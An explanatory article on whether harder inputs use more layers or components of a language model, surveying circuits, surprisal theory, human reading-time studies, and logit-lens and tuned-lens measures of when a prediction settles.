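# Do harder inputs use more layers and components in language models?

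## What it could mean for an input to use more of a model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which have a fixed stack of layers. The smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 12 layers, and the largest has 48. People take longer over harder inputs, such as a tangled sentence or a problem with three steps instead of one. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these networks, want to know whether models likewise use more layers, or more of the parts within the layers, on hard inputs than on easy ones. The answer depends on what counts as use, because a transformer runs all of its layers on every input.

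### From text to a prediction

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then adds its output to this vector, and the running total at each token position is called the residual stream.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several attention heads, and each head copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. That is how the vector at a verb can come to carry information about a noun ten words back. The other part, the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), treats each position separately. It computes thousands of intermediate values, its neurons, from the current vector and combines them into a new vector of the original length. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the work of layer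 $l$ on the residual stream $h_l$ as

$$a_l = \mathrm{SelfAttention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad \hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l$$

$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat{h}_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l$$

where Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. The heads and the MLP only ever add to the stream, so after $L$ layers it equals the starting vector plus everything they contributed:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (a_l + m_l)$$

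A final step converts $h_L$ at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities are the next-token prediction, and one run through all the layers to produce them is a forward pass. The model writes a paragraph by repeatedly appending a token to the text and running another pass.

Researchers use "component" for any unit inside a model whose effect they can count. The number of components in a model depends on how finely they divide it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studies five small open models. Each has between 234 (Google's Gemma 2 2B) and 1,188 (Alibaba's Qwen3 4B) attention heads and MLPs combined, but between 229,376 and 350,208 individual MLP neurons. Other researchers count learned features, which are patterns of activity that a separately trained network picks out.

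### Circuits

Most of these components probably contribute little to any one prediction. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that still produces a given behaviour when a researcher ablates the rest, either by removing their contributions or by replacing them with uninformative ones. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, say that a circuit is usually no more than 5% of the model. They also say that ablating the circuit itself should destroy the behaviour.

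Their example is the phrase "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for a plural verb such as "are". The model has to match the verb to "keys" rather than to the nearer, singular noun "cabinet". To find the components that do this, a researcher also runs the model on "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is", and saves all the internal values. The researcher then runs the original phrase again but swaps in the saved value for one component. If the prediction moves from "are" towards "is", that component matters. To test a whole circuit, the researcher swaps in the saved values everywhere outside it. The share of the model's preference for a plural verb that remains is the circuit's faithfulness.

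Many studies set components to zero, which is simpler than replacing their values with ones saved from a similar sentence. But Hanna and colleagues explain that internal values are seldom zero in normal operation. Zeroing one can put the rest of the network into a state that no real text produces, and a drop in performance may then reflect that state rather than the component's importance. Using the saved values avoids most of this problem.

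To test whether harder inputs use larger circuits, a study has to hold faithfulness constant and let circuit size vary. Li and Subramani instead kept the top-scoring 1, 5, 10, 20 or 30% of components for each input. That suits their purpose, which was to see whether the same components recur, but it gives easy and hard inputs equally large circuits by construction. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) includes an analysis that takes the smallest circuit whose faithfulness exceeds 0.85. When circuits were fixed at 2.5% of the model, the circuit for one spelling task could also do arithmetic reasonably well, probably because it held connections that spelling did not need. Letting circuit size vary reduced this overlap.

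### Three readings of "using more"

A forward pass runs every head and every MLP on every token, so two sentences with the same number of tokens take the same number of multiplications, even if one is much harder. Longer texts require more, and a model that writes out its reasoning runs more passes, but each token still goes through the same stack of layers. "Using more" of the model therefore cannot mean doing more arithmetic within a pass, but it could mean at least three other things.

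Using more of a model could mean that the prediction settles at a later layer. The residual stream has the same format after every layer, so researchers can use the logit lens or the tuned lens to convert it into a next-token prediction partway through the model and see when the final answer appears. The layer at which this happens depends on more than how unlikely the word was. In *The Depth of a Prediction*, Riccio and Maturo (2026) compared words with about the same final surprisal, the negative log probability a model gives to the word that occurs. Some of these words came close to their final surprisal in the early layers, while others kept a high surprisal through much more of the network.

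It could also mean that more components causally affect the prediction, meaning that a circuit needs more of them to reach a given faithfulness. Or it could mean that more neurons or features are active, with values above some threshold. Activity is the easiest of the three to measure because it requires no intervention, but it is the weakest evidence of what affects the prediction. A highly active neuron can add a vector that doesn't affect the next token, and two active neurons can cancel each other out.

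An invented example shows how the three can differ. A toy model has six layers, each with four attention heads and one MLP of 100 neurons, for a total of 30 heads and MLPs and 600 neurons. The model receives three prompts.

| Prompt | Prediction | Settles after layer | Heads and MLPs that matter | Active neurons at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The password is plum. Again, the password is | plum | 5 | 2 | 40 |
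| Once upon a | time | 2 | 8 | 40 |
| Paris, Rome, Oslo, once upon a | time | 2 | 8 | 150 |

With the password prompt, the top prediction is a common word such as "a" until layer 5, where one head finds the token that followed the previous "is" and copies it. That head depends on one in layer 2 that marks each token with the token before it. The prediction settles late, but the circuit needs only these two heads. "Once upon a" is a stock phrase, and eight components in the first two layers each raise the probability of "time" by a small amount. The prediction settles early, but a faithful circuit has to keep nearly all eight. Adding the city names to this prompt changes neither of these facts, but it activates another 110 neurons at the last token, whose outputs have no effect on the prediction of "time". The password prompt therefore uses the most of the model when measured by settling layer,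 and the prompt with the city names uses the most when measured by active neurons. When measured by the number of components that matter, both versions of the "Once upon a" prompt use more than the password prompt.

Something similar happens in real models. Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B, a large open model from Meta. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network only slightly changed what the layers after it did, but it changed the output about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. They think the late layers mostly refine a prediction, each more or less independently of the others. If they are right, a layer can affect the output without being a step in a longer computation, so counting the layers that affect the output would overstate how many steps the model took.

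### Where the expectation comes from

The idea that harder input should recruit more of a network is older than language models. Its best-known source is a brain-imaging study in *Science*, *Brain Activation Modulated by Sentence Comprehension* (Just, Carpenter and colleagues, 1996). Fifteen college-age volunteers read sentences during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a proxy for neural activity. The three types of sentence had the same number of words and nearly the same vocabulary. The simplest joined two clauses: "The reporter attacked the senator and admitted the error." The next put one clause inside the other: "The reporter that attacked the senator admitted the error." In the hardest, the first noun was the subject of one clause and the object of the other: "The reporter that the senator attacked admitted the error." After each sentence,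 the volunteers judged whether a statement about it was true or false. Their processing times and error rates rose from each type to the next, so their behavior as well as the grammar supported the ordering by difficulty.

The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, here about 3 by 3 by 5 millimetres. Just and colleagues counted a voxel as active if its signal during reading exceeded its signal during rest by a strict statistical threshold. In Wernicke's area, a language region in the left temporal lobe, the number of active voxels rose reliably with each step in complexity. The matching region on the right side showed the same trend with about a quarter as many voxels. The evidence is weaker for Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe. The original scans covered it poorly, so the counts come from only five volunteers, and the average signal there rose only from 1.8% above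 rest for the simplest sentences to 1.97% for the hardest. The extra voxels lay next to those that simpler sentences activated. The researchers concluded that the brain handles higher demand by using more tissue within each area.

A count of voxels above a threshold cannot quite establish that more tissue is involved. If the same tissue responds a little more strongly, voxels that were just under the threshold will cross it and the count will go up. Extra voxels at the edges of the active region could reflect either more tissue or a stronger response from the same tissue.

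Two later studies support the general direction of the result more than the voxel count, because they measured how active the language areas were, not how much tissue was involved. *Incremental Language Comprehension Difficulty Predicts Activity in the Language Network* (Wehbe, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared behavioural signs of difficulty with brain activity. It found a link in the language areas of both hemispheres, but none in the multiple demand network, a set of regions that respond to many kinds of demanding task. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, used GPT-2 XL to pick sentences that should provoke an especially strong or weak response, then tested them on new volunteers. Odd sentences such as "Turin loves me not, nor will" produced a much stronger response than "We were sitting on the couch."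 Surprisal and well-formedness largely determined the strength of the response. Some of the rise in 1996 may also have come from the effort of answering the true-or-false questions. In *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, sentences with an active task attached raised activity in the multiple demand network, and task demands raised responses in the language areas too.

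A voxel count measures activity, like a count of active neurons in a language model. It doesn't show which of the active voxels the reader needed to understand the sentence. Anyone who expects harder sentences to need larger circuits because of the 1996 result is inferring causal importance from activity, and the toy model shows that one can change without the other.

The architecture gives a separate reason to expect harder inputs to use more layers. To name the mother of the author of *Frankenstein*, a model that works step by step must first identify Mary Shelley and then look up her mother. A forward pass has no loops, so a result from one layer is available only to later layers. Csordás and colleagues reason that problems with more steps should therefore use more layers, with the later steps in later layers. This argument assumes that the model works step by step, since a model that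 had memorised the answer would not need the intermediate result.

Circuit size matters to people who hope to check an AI system's reasoning by examining its circuits. Suppose a model recommends a course of action, and an auditor wants to know whether the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the recommendation. The auditor could examine every part of a circuit with thirty parts, but would need automated help with thirty thousand. The reasoning most in need of checking tends to be long and difficult, so the method's prospects depend heavily on whether circuits grow with difficulty. They also depend on the choice of component. A tenth of Qwen3 4B's heads and MLPs is about 119 items, which a person could go through, whereas a tenth of the neurons in a model with 350,208 of them is about 35,000. But the shorter list may not explain much. When Li and Subramani ablated a task's own circuit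 of heads and MLPs, accuracy on that task fell only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than when they ablated the circuits of other tasks, depending on how they had found the circuits.

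## Choosing a measure of difficulty

To test whether harder inputs use more of a model, researchers first have to rank inputs by difficulty. They can time people as they read, count people's misunderstandings, or use a language model's probabilities. They can also make inputs harder deliberately by adding nested clauses or reasoning steps. These rankings disagree often enough that the choice of measure can determine the result.

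### Reading times and comprehension

Most measures of processing difficulty, meaning how much effort an input takes a human to read, are times. In self-paced reading, the sentence first appears as a row of dashes. Each press of the space bar reveals the next word and turns the previous one back into dashes, and the time until the next press counts as the revealed word's reading time. Trouble with a word often slows people down one or two words later, an effect called spillover, so studies usually time the following words too. Readers can't look back, and each reading time includes everything they did before pressing the bar, from recognising the word to recovering from a misreading.

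Eye tracking separates some of this by using a camera to record where a reader's eyes rest, and for how long, while the whole sentence is visible. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) uses four common measures. Suppose a reader looks at a word for 250 milliseconds (ms), goes back to an earlier word for 300 ms, returns for 200 ms and then moves on.

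| Measure | What it includes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| First fixation duration | The first time the eyes rest on the word | 250 ms |
| First-pass or gaze duration | All time on the word before the eyes first leave it | 250 ms |
| Go-past duration | All time from first reaching the word until the eyes move beyond it, including rereading | 750 ms |
| Total duration | All time on the word, including later returns | 450 ms |

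In ordinary text, the four measures are usually close. In one of the two collections that Michaelov and Levy used, readers' eyes rested on 82.5% of words only once during the first pass. The measures differ more when readers go back to earlier words, so go-past duration is the one to use for sentences that people misread at first.

None of these times shows whether the reader understood the sentence. To test that, researchers ask a question afterward and record the answer, and sometimes the response time. A language model has no equivalent of a slow response within one forward pass, but it can answer the same question, so researchers can compare its errors directly with people's.

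### Surprisal

In bits, the surprisal of a word is

$$\text{surprisal}(w_t) = -\log_2 p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Each halving of a word's probability adds one bit to its surprisal, so a word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and a word with a probability of 1/16 has 4 bits. In surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy extended in 2008, the effort needed to process a word is proportional to its surprisal. In the strong form of the theory, all other sources of difficulty, such as rare words and complex grammar, matter only because they make words less predictable.

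Levy's argument for the theory treats reading as updating beliefs word by word. Suppose a reader assigns a probability to every way the sentence could turn out. A new word rules out the possibilities that don't fit it, and the probabilities of the rest all grow by the same factor, $1/p(w_t)$, so that they add up to 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how much beliefs have changed, is the average logarithm of this factor under the new beliefs. Since the factor is the same for every remaining possibility, the average is $\log 1/p(w_t)$, the surprisal.

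The probability in this theory is the reader's, which nobody can observe directly. The traditional estimate is cloze probability, the share of people who supply a given word when asked to continue a sentence. *Cloze, Frequency, Surprisal, or Plausibility?* (2026) compared several predictors of difficulty on 11 types of sentence and found cloze probability the most robust. But a survey of a hundred people can't distinguish a word with a probability of one in a thousand from one with a probability of one in a hundred thousand, a difference of 6.6 bits in surprisal. Researchers therefore usually take the probabilities from a language model.

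That substitution is only roughly right. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, compared three small models with people's completions of about 3,000 sentences. The best correlation between a model and people was 0.45, and agreement was worse for less likely words. They also object to treating different models' surprisals as interchangeable. The final probabilities of GPT-2 and Pythia, another open model, correlated at 0.92, but GPT-2's probabilities changed sharply at the last layer while Pythia's developed gradually. Two models with almost the same surprisals could therefore give different answers about how many layers harder inputs use.

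### Sentences that people misread at first

Surprisal predicts reading times fairly well across ordinary text. Garden-path sentences, in which readers settle on one structure and then meet a word that doesn't fit it, are a harder test. One example is "The suspect sent the file deserves further investigation after the murder trial." Most people take "sent" as the main verb, with the suspect as the sender. That reading fails at "deserves", because the sentence means that the suspect who was sent the file deserves investigation. Adding "who was" before "sent" removes the ambiguity, so the extra time people spend on "deserves" without those words measures how much the ambiguity slows them down.

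Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2023), in *Surprisal does not explain syntactic disambiguation difficulty*, collected self-paced reading times for such pairs and found that surprisal underestimated how much the ambiguity slowed readers. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, summarise the gap for sentences like the one about the suspect. GPT-2's surprisal is about 4 bits higher in the ambiguous version, and in ordinary sentences each bit adds about 2 ms of reading time. Surprisal theory therefore predicts a delay of about 8 ms over the disambiguating word and the next two, but the actual delay was more than 300 ms.

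Self-paced reading can't show what readers do during those 300 ms. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 368 people as they read difficult sentences, matched easier versions and ordinary sentences from news and fiction. They used the ordinary sentences to estimate how much each bit of surprisal adds to each measure, then applied that rate to the difficult ones. They did this with 409 kinds of surprisal estimate, from models of several designs and sizes. They also distinguished between times when a reader's eyes moved forward from the word and times when they went back. The table shows how much ambiguity added to each measure, averaged over three garden-path constructions, next to the highest prediction from surprisal.

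| Measure | Disambiguating word: readers | Predicted | Next word: readers | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the word when the eyes then moved forward | 17 ms | 12 ms | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| Increase in how often the eyes went back | 92% | 8% | 102% | 21% |
| Go-past time when the eyes went back | 313 ms | 29 ms | 584 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal comes close to predicting the extra reading time when people read straight on, but it misses nearly all of the rereading. Among words with a surprisal of 12 to 15 bits, go-past time averaged 802 ms in ordinary sentences and 1,840 ms in garden-path sentences, so no single conversion from bits to milliseconds can fit both. Timkey and colleagues conclude that surprisal accounts for routine reading but not for the extra time spent noticing and repairing a wrong structure. But the readers whose eyes moved forward may have been those who had never settled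 on the wrong structure, in which case surprisal works only when no repair is needed.

Defenders of surprisal theory can reply that models are simply better than people at keeping alternatives in mind. A model's probability for the next word in effect averages over the possible structures $s$ of the text so far:

$$p(w \mid \text{text}) = \sum_s p(w \mid s, \text{text})\, p(s \mid \text{text})$$

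Suppose the usual reading has a probability of 0.9 and gives "deserves" a probability of 0.001, while the correct reading has a probability of 0.1 and gives it 0.2. The weighted average is about 0.021, or 5.6 bits. A reader who had dropped the correct reading would be left with 0.001, or 10 bits. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen tested this idea with models that build explicit sentence structures and can keep from one to 1,000 of them. Keeping fewer increased the predicted delays, but they remained far too small, even when the researchers removed every structure compatible with the correct reading. This may be because losing the correct reading adds too few bits. In the example above, it adds about 4.4, which is only about 9 ms at 2 ms per bit.

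Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, trained GPT-2 further so that its surprisals matched human reading times on garden-path sentences, then tested it on sentences with different ambiguous verbs. The share of the human delay that the smallest GPT-2 accounted for at the word after the disambiguating one rose from 7–19% before this training, depending on the construction, to 73–83% afterwards. The model also fit reading times in ordinary text better, though it became worse at predicting the text.

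Some set of probabilities can therefore reproduce much of the delay, so the failure of existing models doesn't refute surprisal theory. But Yoshida and colleagues recognise that the theory becomes hard to refute if researchers may adjust the probabilities until they fit. The method worked less well on a different contrast, between two kinds of relative clause, where the best model captured only 22% of the human effect. The training data were also self-paced reading times, which don't separate reading forward from rereading. Whether or not surprisal theory is right, the surprisal of an unadjusted model is a poor measure of human difficulty in these sentences.

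A measure based only on changes in sentence structure does somewhat better. In *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026) calculated how much each word shifts a parser's probabilities over possible structures, ignoring how likely the word itself was. Unlike surprisal, this measure ranked the three constructions in the same order of difficulty that human readers showed. But it underestimated the delays and could not explain why some sentences of the same type were harder than others.

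### Sentences that strain memory

Some sentences are difficult without being ambiguous. A center-embedded sentence has a clause in the middle of another clause, and the pattern can repeat, as in "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat." This means that the student liked the teacher, the teacher called the man, and the man sat. A reader has to remember three nouns and then match them to three verbs in reverse order.

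Nusbaumer, de-Dios-Flores and colleagues (2026), in *STRUCTURALCOST*, measured the effort of holding a noun in memory until its verb arrives. In a self-paced reading study with 475 people, they kept the subject and main verb the same, varied the words between them, and limited the sentences to 13 to 15 words. In one set, the sentences began with "The violinist", followed by the varied words and then "leaves the stage".

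| Words between subject and verb | Mean reading time at the main verb |
|---|---|
| None | 490 ms |
| in the large orchestra | 512 ms |
| that followed the conductor | 539 ms |
| that the conductor followed | 583 ms |
| that followed the conductor that worked in the orchestra | 504 ms |
| that the conductor that the whole orchestra admired followed | 553 ms |

The three insertions each put four words between subject and verb, but a clause slowed readers more than a simple phrase, and the clause with its own subject slowed them most. Surprisal again predicted very little of this slowdown. Using rates from a separate collection of stories, the four models that Nusbaumer and colleagues could test predicted effects between a 3 ms speed-up and a 2 ms delay, while the actual delays ranged from 14 to 93 ms.

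In the last two rows, adding a second clause made people read the verb faster, although it should have added to the load on memory. Nusbaumer and colleagues suggest that readers may have adapted to the structure after meeting it once in the same sentence. Alternatively, some readers may have given up on working out who did what and kept reading. The data can't distinguish these explanations, because a software error meant the experiment saved each person's overall comprehension score but not their answers to individual questions. A short reading time can mean that a sentence was easy or that the reader stopped trying, which is a good reason to collect individual answers alongside reading times.

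### Where people and models disagree

People and models also struggle with different sentences when they answer comprehension questions. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) gave the same questions to people and 31 models. Four of the seven sentence structures they tested were garden paths, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", followed by "Did the man hunt the deer?" The others were center-embedded sentences with two nested clauses, sentences with two easily confused nouns, and sentences with several negations, such as "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored."

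| | People | GPT-5, low reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Garden-path sentences | 25.8% correct | 46.8% correct |
| Other difficult structures | 32.4% correct | 93.7% correct |
| Center-embedded sentences alone | 32.3% correct | 98.0% correct |

People found both groups of structures hard, while GPT-5 had serious trouble only with the garden paths. Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that the other structures mainly strain working memory, which models have more of than people, whereas garden paths require a reader to discard a wrong interpretation. The procedure may have widened the gap between people and models, because people saw each word for 400 ms, could not go back, and had five seconds to answer, while the models had the whole sentence available throughout. GPT-5's average over all seven structures also rose from 65.6% to 88.9% when it could reason at length before answering, so its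 errors on garden paths did not reflect a fixed limit.

Error rates stop being useful when a model is too weak or too strong. Each difficult sentence in the study had an easier counterpart, and models usually did worse on the difficult one, as people did. But the weakest models failed on both sentences and the strongest succeeded on both, so the two can't be ranked by error rate for those models, even if the models process them differently internally.

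In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) varied difficulty by nesting one to six clauses in a sentence. "The cat that the dog chased meowed" is level 1, and "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed" is level 2. Without extended reasoning, three 2025 models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek fell from about 80% correct at level 1 to between 24 and 52% at level 6. Human accuracy on plausible sentences was 83, 67, 39 and 72% at levels 1 to 4. The rise at level 4 is little evidence of a real recovery, since each human figure comes from three people answering six questions about one sentence.

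Much of the difference between the steep fall in this study and GPT-5's near-perfect score on center-embedded sentences comes from the questions. Amouyal and colleagues asked who did what to whom at level 2. On simple questions like these, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 88% at level 2 and 81% at level 6 when the sentences were plausible. On questions about chains of cause and effect, it scored 47% and 18%. With implausible sentences such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail", its score on the simple questions at level 6 dropped to 43%. The type of question and the plausibility of the sentence can therefore affect difficulty as much as the number of nested clauses. Each extra clause also makes the sentence longer, so a study that finds models using more layers or components at higher levels has to rule out length as the cause.

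### Why larger models fit reading times worse

*Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) found that surprisal from larger models matches human reading times less closely, even though larger models are better at predicting text. It compared 17 models from three families, ranging from about 124 million to 66 billion parameters, on self-paced reading and eye-tracking data. Within each family, the smallest model fitted human times best and every increase in size made the fit worse. The larger models' surprisals led to predicted times that were too short for nouns, adjectives and names. Oh and Schuler attribute this to large models having memorised so much text that they can anticipate words an ordinary reader can't.

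Michaelov and Levy argue instead that eye movements in ordinary reading follow simple statistics like those in an n-gram model, which predicts each word from only the few words before it. A bigram model uses just one. People usually spend less than 250 ms on a word, and eye movements take time to prepare, so readers often have to decide when to move on before fully working out how the earlier words fit together. In their data, probabilities based on one or two words correlated with reading times better than those based on three to five.

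They then followed the Pythia models through training. The models' surprisals fitted reading times best at about the time when their predictions most resembled those of n-gram models, and the fit declined as the models learned more complex patterns. The same relationship held for two other model families and a second set of eye-tracking data. Resemblance to n-grams explains more precisely than memorisation when the fit gets worse, but the evidence is correlational. At their best, the neural models fitted reading times slightly better than the raw n-grams did, so readers may be sensitive to something else that small models learn.

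Both explanations allow for larger models to be more like people in some respects. In the comprehension study by Amouyal and colleagues, models with more parameters ranked the seven structures in an order closer to the human one. The highest correlation was 0.93, for OpenAI's o4-mini, though a ranking of seven items is limited evidence for a trend. Timkey and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models predicted smaller garden-path delays, which matched human reading times less closely. The effect of scale on how closely a model's difficulties resemble people's therefore depends on whether the comparison uses errors or reading times.

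### Matching the measure to the question

The measure should match whose difficulty the study is about, and whether the study concerns single words or whole questions. Reading times and surprisal apply to single words, so a researcher can compare them with the layers or components used for a single prediction. Errors and numbers of steps apply to whole questions.

| Does the model use more of itself on… | Measure of difficulty | What to control or check |
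|---|---|---|
| words that slow people down? | Self-paced reading time or first-pass duration | Word length, word frequency and surprisal |
| words that make people revise their reading? | How often the eyes go back, and go-past duration | A matched sentence without the ambiguity |
| words that it considers unlikely? | Its own surprisal | Word frequency |
| questions that it tends to get wrong? | Its own error rate | A matched, easier version of each question |
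| tasks that require more steps? | Levels set by the task, such as nested clauses or facts to combine | Input length, and whether the model answered correctly |

A model's own surprisal needs particular care because it comes from the same final prediction that many measures of depth track from layer to layer, so the two may correlate partly because of how they are calculated. Human reading times avoid this problem because they come from outside the model. But people also slow down at long and rare words, which a model might treat differently for reasons unrelated to effort. The most informative comparison uses pairs of relative clauses, such as those containing "the kids followed" and "followed the kids", that have the same words and differ only in structure.

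## Measuring how many layers an input uses

After ranking inputs by difficulty, researchers measure how much of the model's depth each one uses. Some read a prediction out of every layer and note the layer after which it stops changing. Others measure how much each layer adds to the residual stream, or disable part of the computation and see how the output changes. Their results can differ by half the model's depth or more, so a layer count means little unless the reader knows which method produced it.

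### Reading a prediction partway through

To make its final prediction, a model multiplies the last vector in the residual stream by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same step to the vector after an earlier layer $l$:

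$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$

The last vector is $h_l$ plus everything that later layers add, so the logit lens gives the prediction the model would make if those layers added nothing.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens works reasonably well for GPT-2 but badly for several other models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the lens also systematically favoured some tokens. At most layers, its average probabilities differed from those of the final layer by 4 to 5 bits of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. By comparison, the average probabilities of a small Pythia model and one about 75 times larger differed by 0.0068 bits.

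The likely cause is that middle layers store information in a format that $W_U$ does not fit. The tuned lens therefore adds a correction for each layer, a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$:

$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_l h_l + b_l))$$

Belrose and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained only the corrections, to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction. The corrected predictions were much less biased and closer to the final one.

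But the tuned lens's correction also changes what it measures. Suppose that the vector after layer 10 represents "the capital of France" and that a later layer turns this into "Paris". A tuned lens might learn the same conversion and show "Paris" at layer 10, before the model has made the conversion itself. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, chose the logit lens for this reason. They wanted to know how close a vector was to a state from which the answer could be read directly, not what further processing would turn it into. However, the logit lens can miss an answer that is present in another format.

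The two lenses can give opposite results for the early layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), the top early predictions were mostly very common tokens with the tuned lens, but mostly tokens from outside the thousand most common with the logit lens. The paper attributes the difference to the logit lens failing on early layers. It also tested whether the tuned lens was artificially favouring common tokens, by training new tuned lenses with changes to how much those tokens counted, and concluded that it was not.

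Tuned lenses also have to be trained well. Riccio and Maturo report that a 2025 revision of the tuned-lens paper describes the publicly released lenses as severely undertrained, and that a different training method brings their predictions much closer to the model's output. A poorly trained lens probably makes predictions appear to settle later than they do.

An example in *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026) shows how much the choice of readout method can affect the result. The paper compared three methods at one position in a text, applying each after every fourth layer of OLMo 3 7B, an open model with 32 layers. The logit lens gave the token the model finally predicted from layer 24 on, the Jacobian lens from layer 20, and the paper's own method from layer 16. This last method carries the vector through the later layers before reading it, so a correct reading at layer 16 does not mean that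 the model had finished by then.

### When the prediction settles

Robert Baldock and colleagues introduced prediction depth for image classifiers in 2021, and Belrose and colleagues adapted it to language models. It is the earliest layer from which the lens's top token always equals the model's final one:

$$\text{prediction depth} = \min\{\,l : \arg\max p_j = \arg\max p_L \ \text{ for all } j \ge l\,\}$$

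If the top tokens at each layer of a six-layer model are "the", "a", "time", "a", "time", "time", the prediction depth is 5. Layer 3 does not count because the top token changes again at layer 4.

To test whether prediction depth is related to difficulty, Belrose and colleagues compared it with how late in training Pythia 12B learned each multiple-choice question. They used 143 saved versions of the model to find the training step after which its answer stopped changing. With the tuned lens, questions learned later tended to have a greater prediction depth in all 11 tasks for which they give results, with rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.66. With the logit lens, the correlations ranged from −0.34 to 0.62. On one task, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens, so the logit lens result alone would suggest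 that harder questions settle earlier.

Because prediction depth tracks only the top-ranked token, it can also miss gradual progress. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a twelve-layer model that reads "A B C A B" and should continue with "C". The logit lens may show "C" entering the top 20 at layer 6 and rising from there, but ranking first only at the last layer. The prediction depth is then 12, the same as if the model had made no progress toward "C" before the last layer. When the actual next word is surprising, prediction depth measures when the model settled on a different word.

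This measure may also miss a real difference if ordinary tokens already settle in the late layers, because harder ones can't settle much later. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) measured the same quantity, which it calls the settling layer, in six recent models. In five of them, more than half of tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. In gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the share was 85%.

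A newer measure uses the whole distribution. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, calculate how far the logit-lens prediction at each layer is from the final one with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$D_l = H\!\left(\tfrac{p_L + p_l}{2}\right) - \tfrac12 H(p_L) - \tfrac12 H(p_l)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens. The divergence, measured in bits, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no tokens in common. A token's settling depth is the first layer at which $D_l$ has fallen to a threshold $g$, set at 0.5. A deep-thinking token is one that settles in roughly the last 15% of the network, which means layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model. The deep-thinking ratio of an answer is the share of its tokens that are deep-thinking tokens.

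Chen and colleagues describe their definition of settling depth as strict, but it uses the smallest divergence so far, so a token counts as settled once $D_l$ falls below the threshold, even if it rises again. With a threshold of 0.5, divergences of 0.9, 0.4, 0.8, 0.7 and 0 give a settling depth of 2, although the prediction was far from final at layers 3 and 4. In a test on science questions, the choice of threshold also affected the ratio's relationship with accuracy, which was noticeably flatter at $g = 0.25$ than at 0.5 or 0.75.

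### Resolution depth

Riccio and Maturo's resolution depth follows the word that actually occurs. They read its surprisal $s_i$ after every layer, starting with $s_0$ before the first, and calculate the average depth at which it changes, weighted by the size of each change:

$$D = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{L} v_i\,|s_i - s_{i-1}|}{\sum_{i=1}^{L} |s_i - s_{i-1}|}, \qquad v_i = \frac{i-\frac12}{L}$$

The position $v_i$ is the midpoint of layer $i$ as a fraction of the network's depth. In a four-layer model, the midpoints are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875.

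| Surprisal | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | After layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early word | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Late word | 10 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 3 |

The early word's surprisal changes by 6 in the first layer and 1 in the second. The late word's surprisal changes by 1, 4 and 2 in the last three layers.

$$D_{\text{early}} = \frac{6(0.125) + 1(0.375)}{7} = 0.16$$

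$$D_{\text{late}} = \frac{1(0.375) + 4(0.625) + 2(0.875)}{7} = 0.66$$

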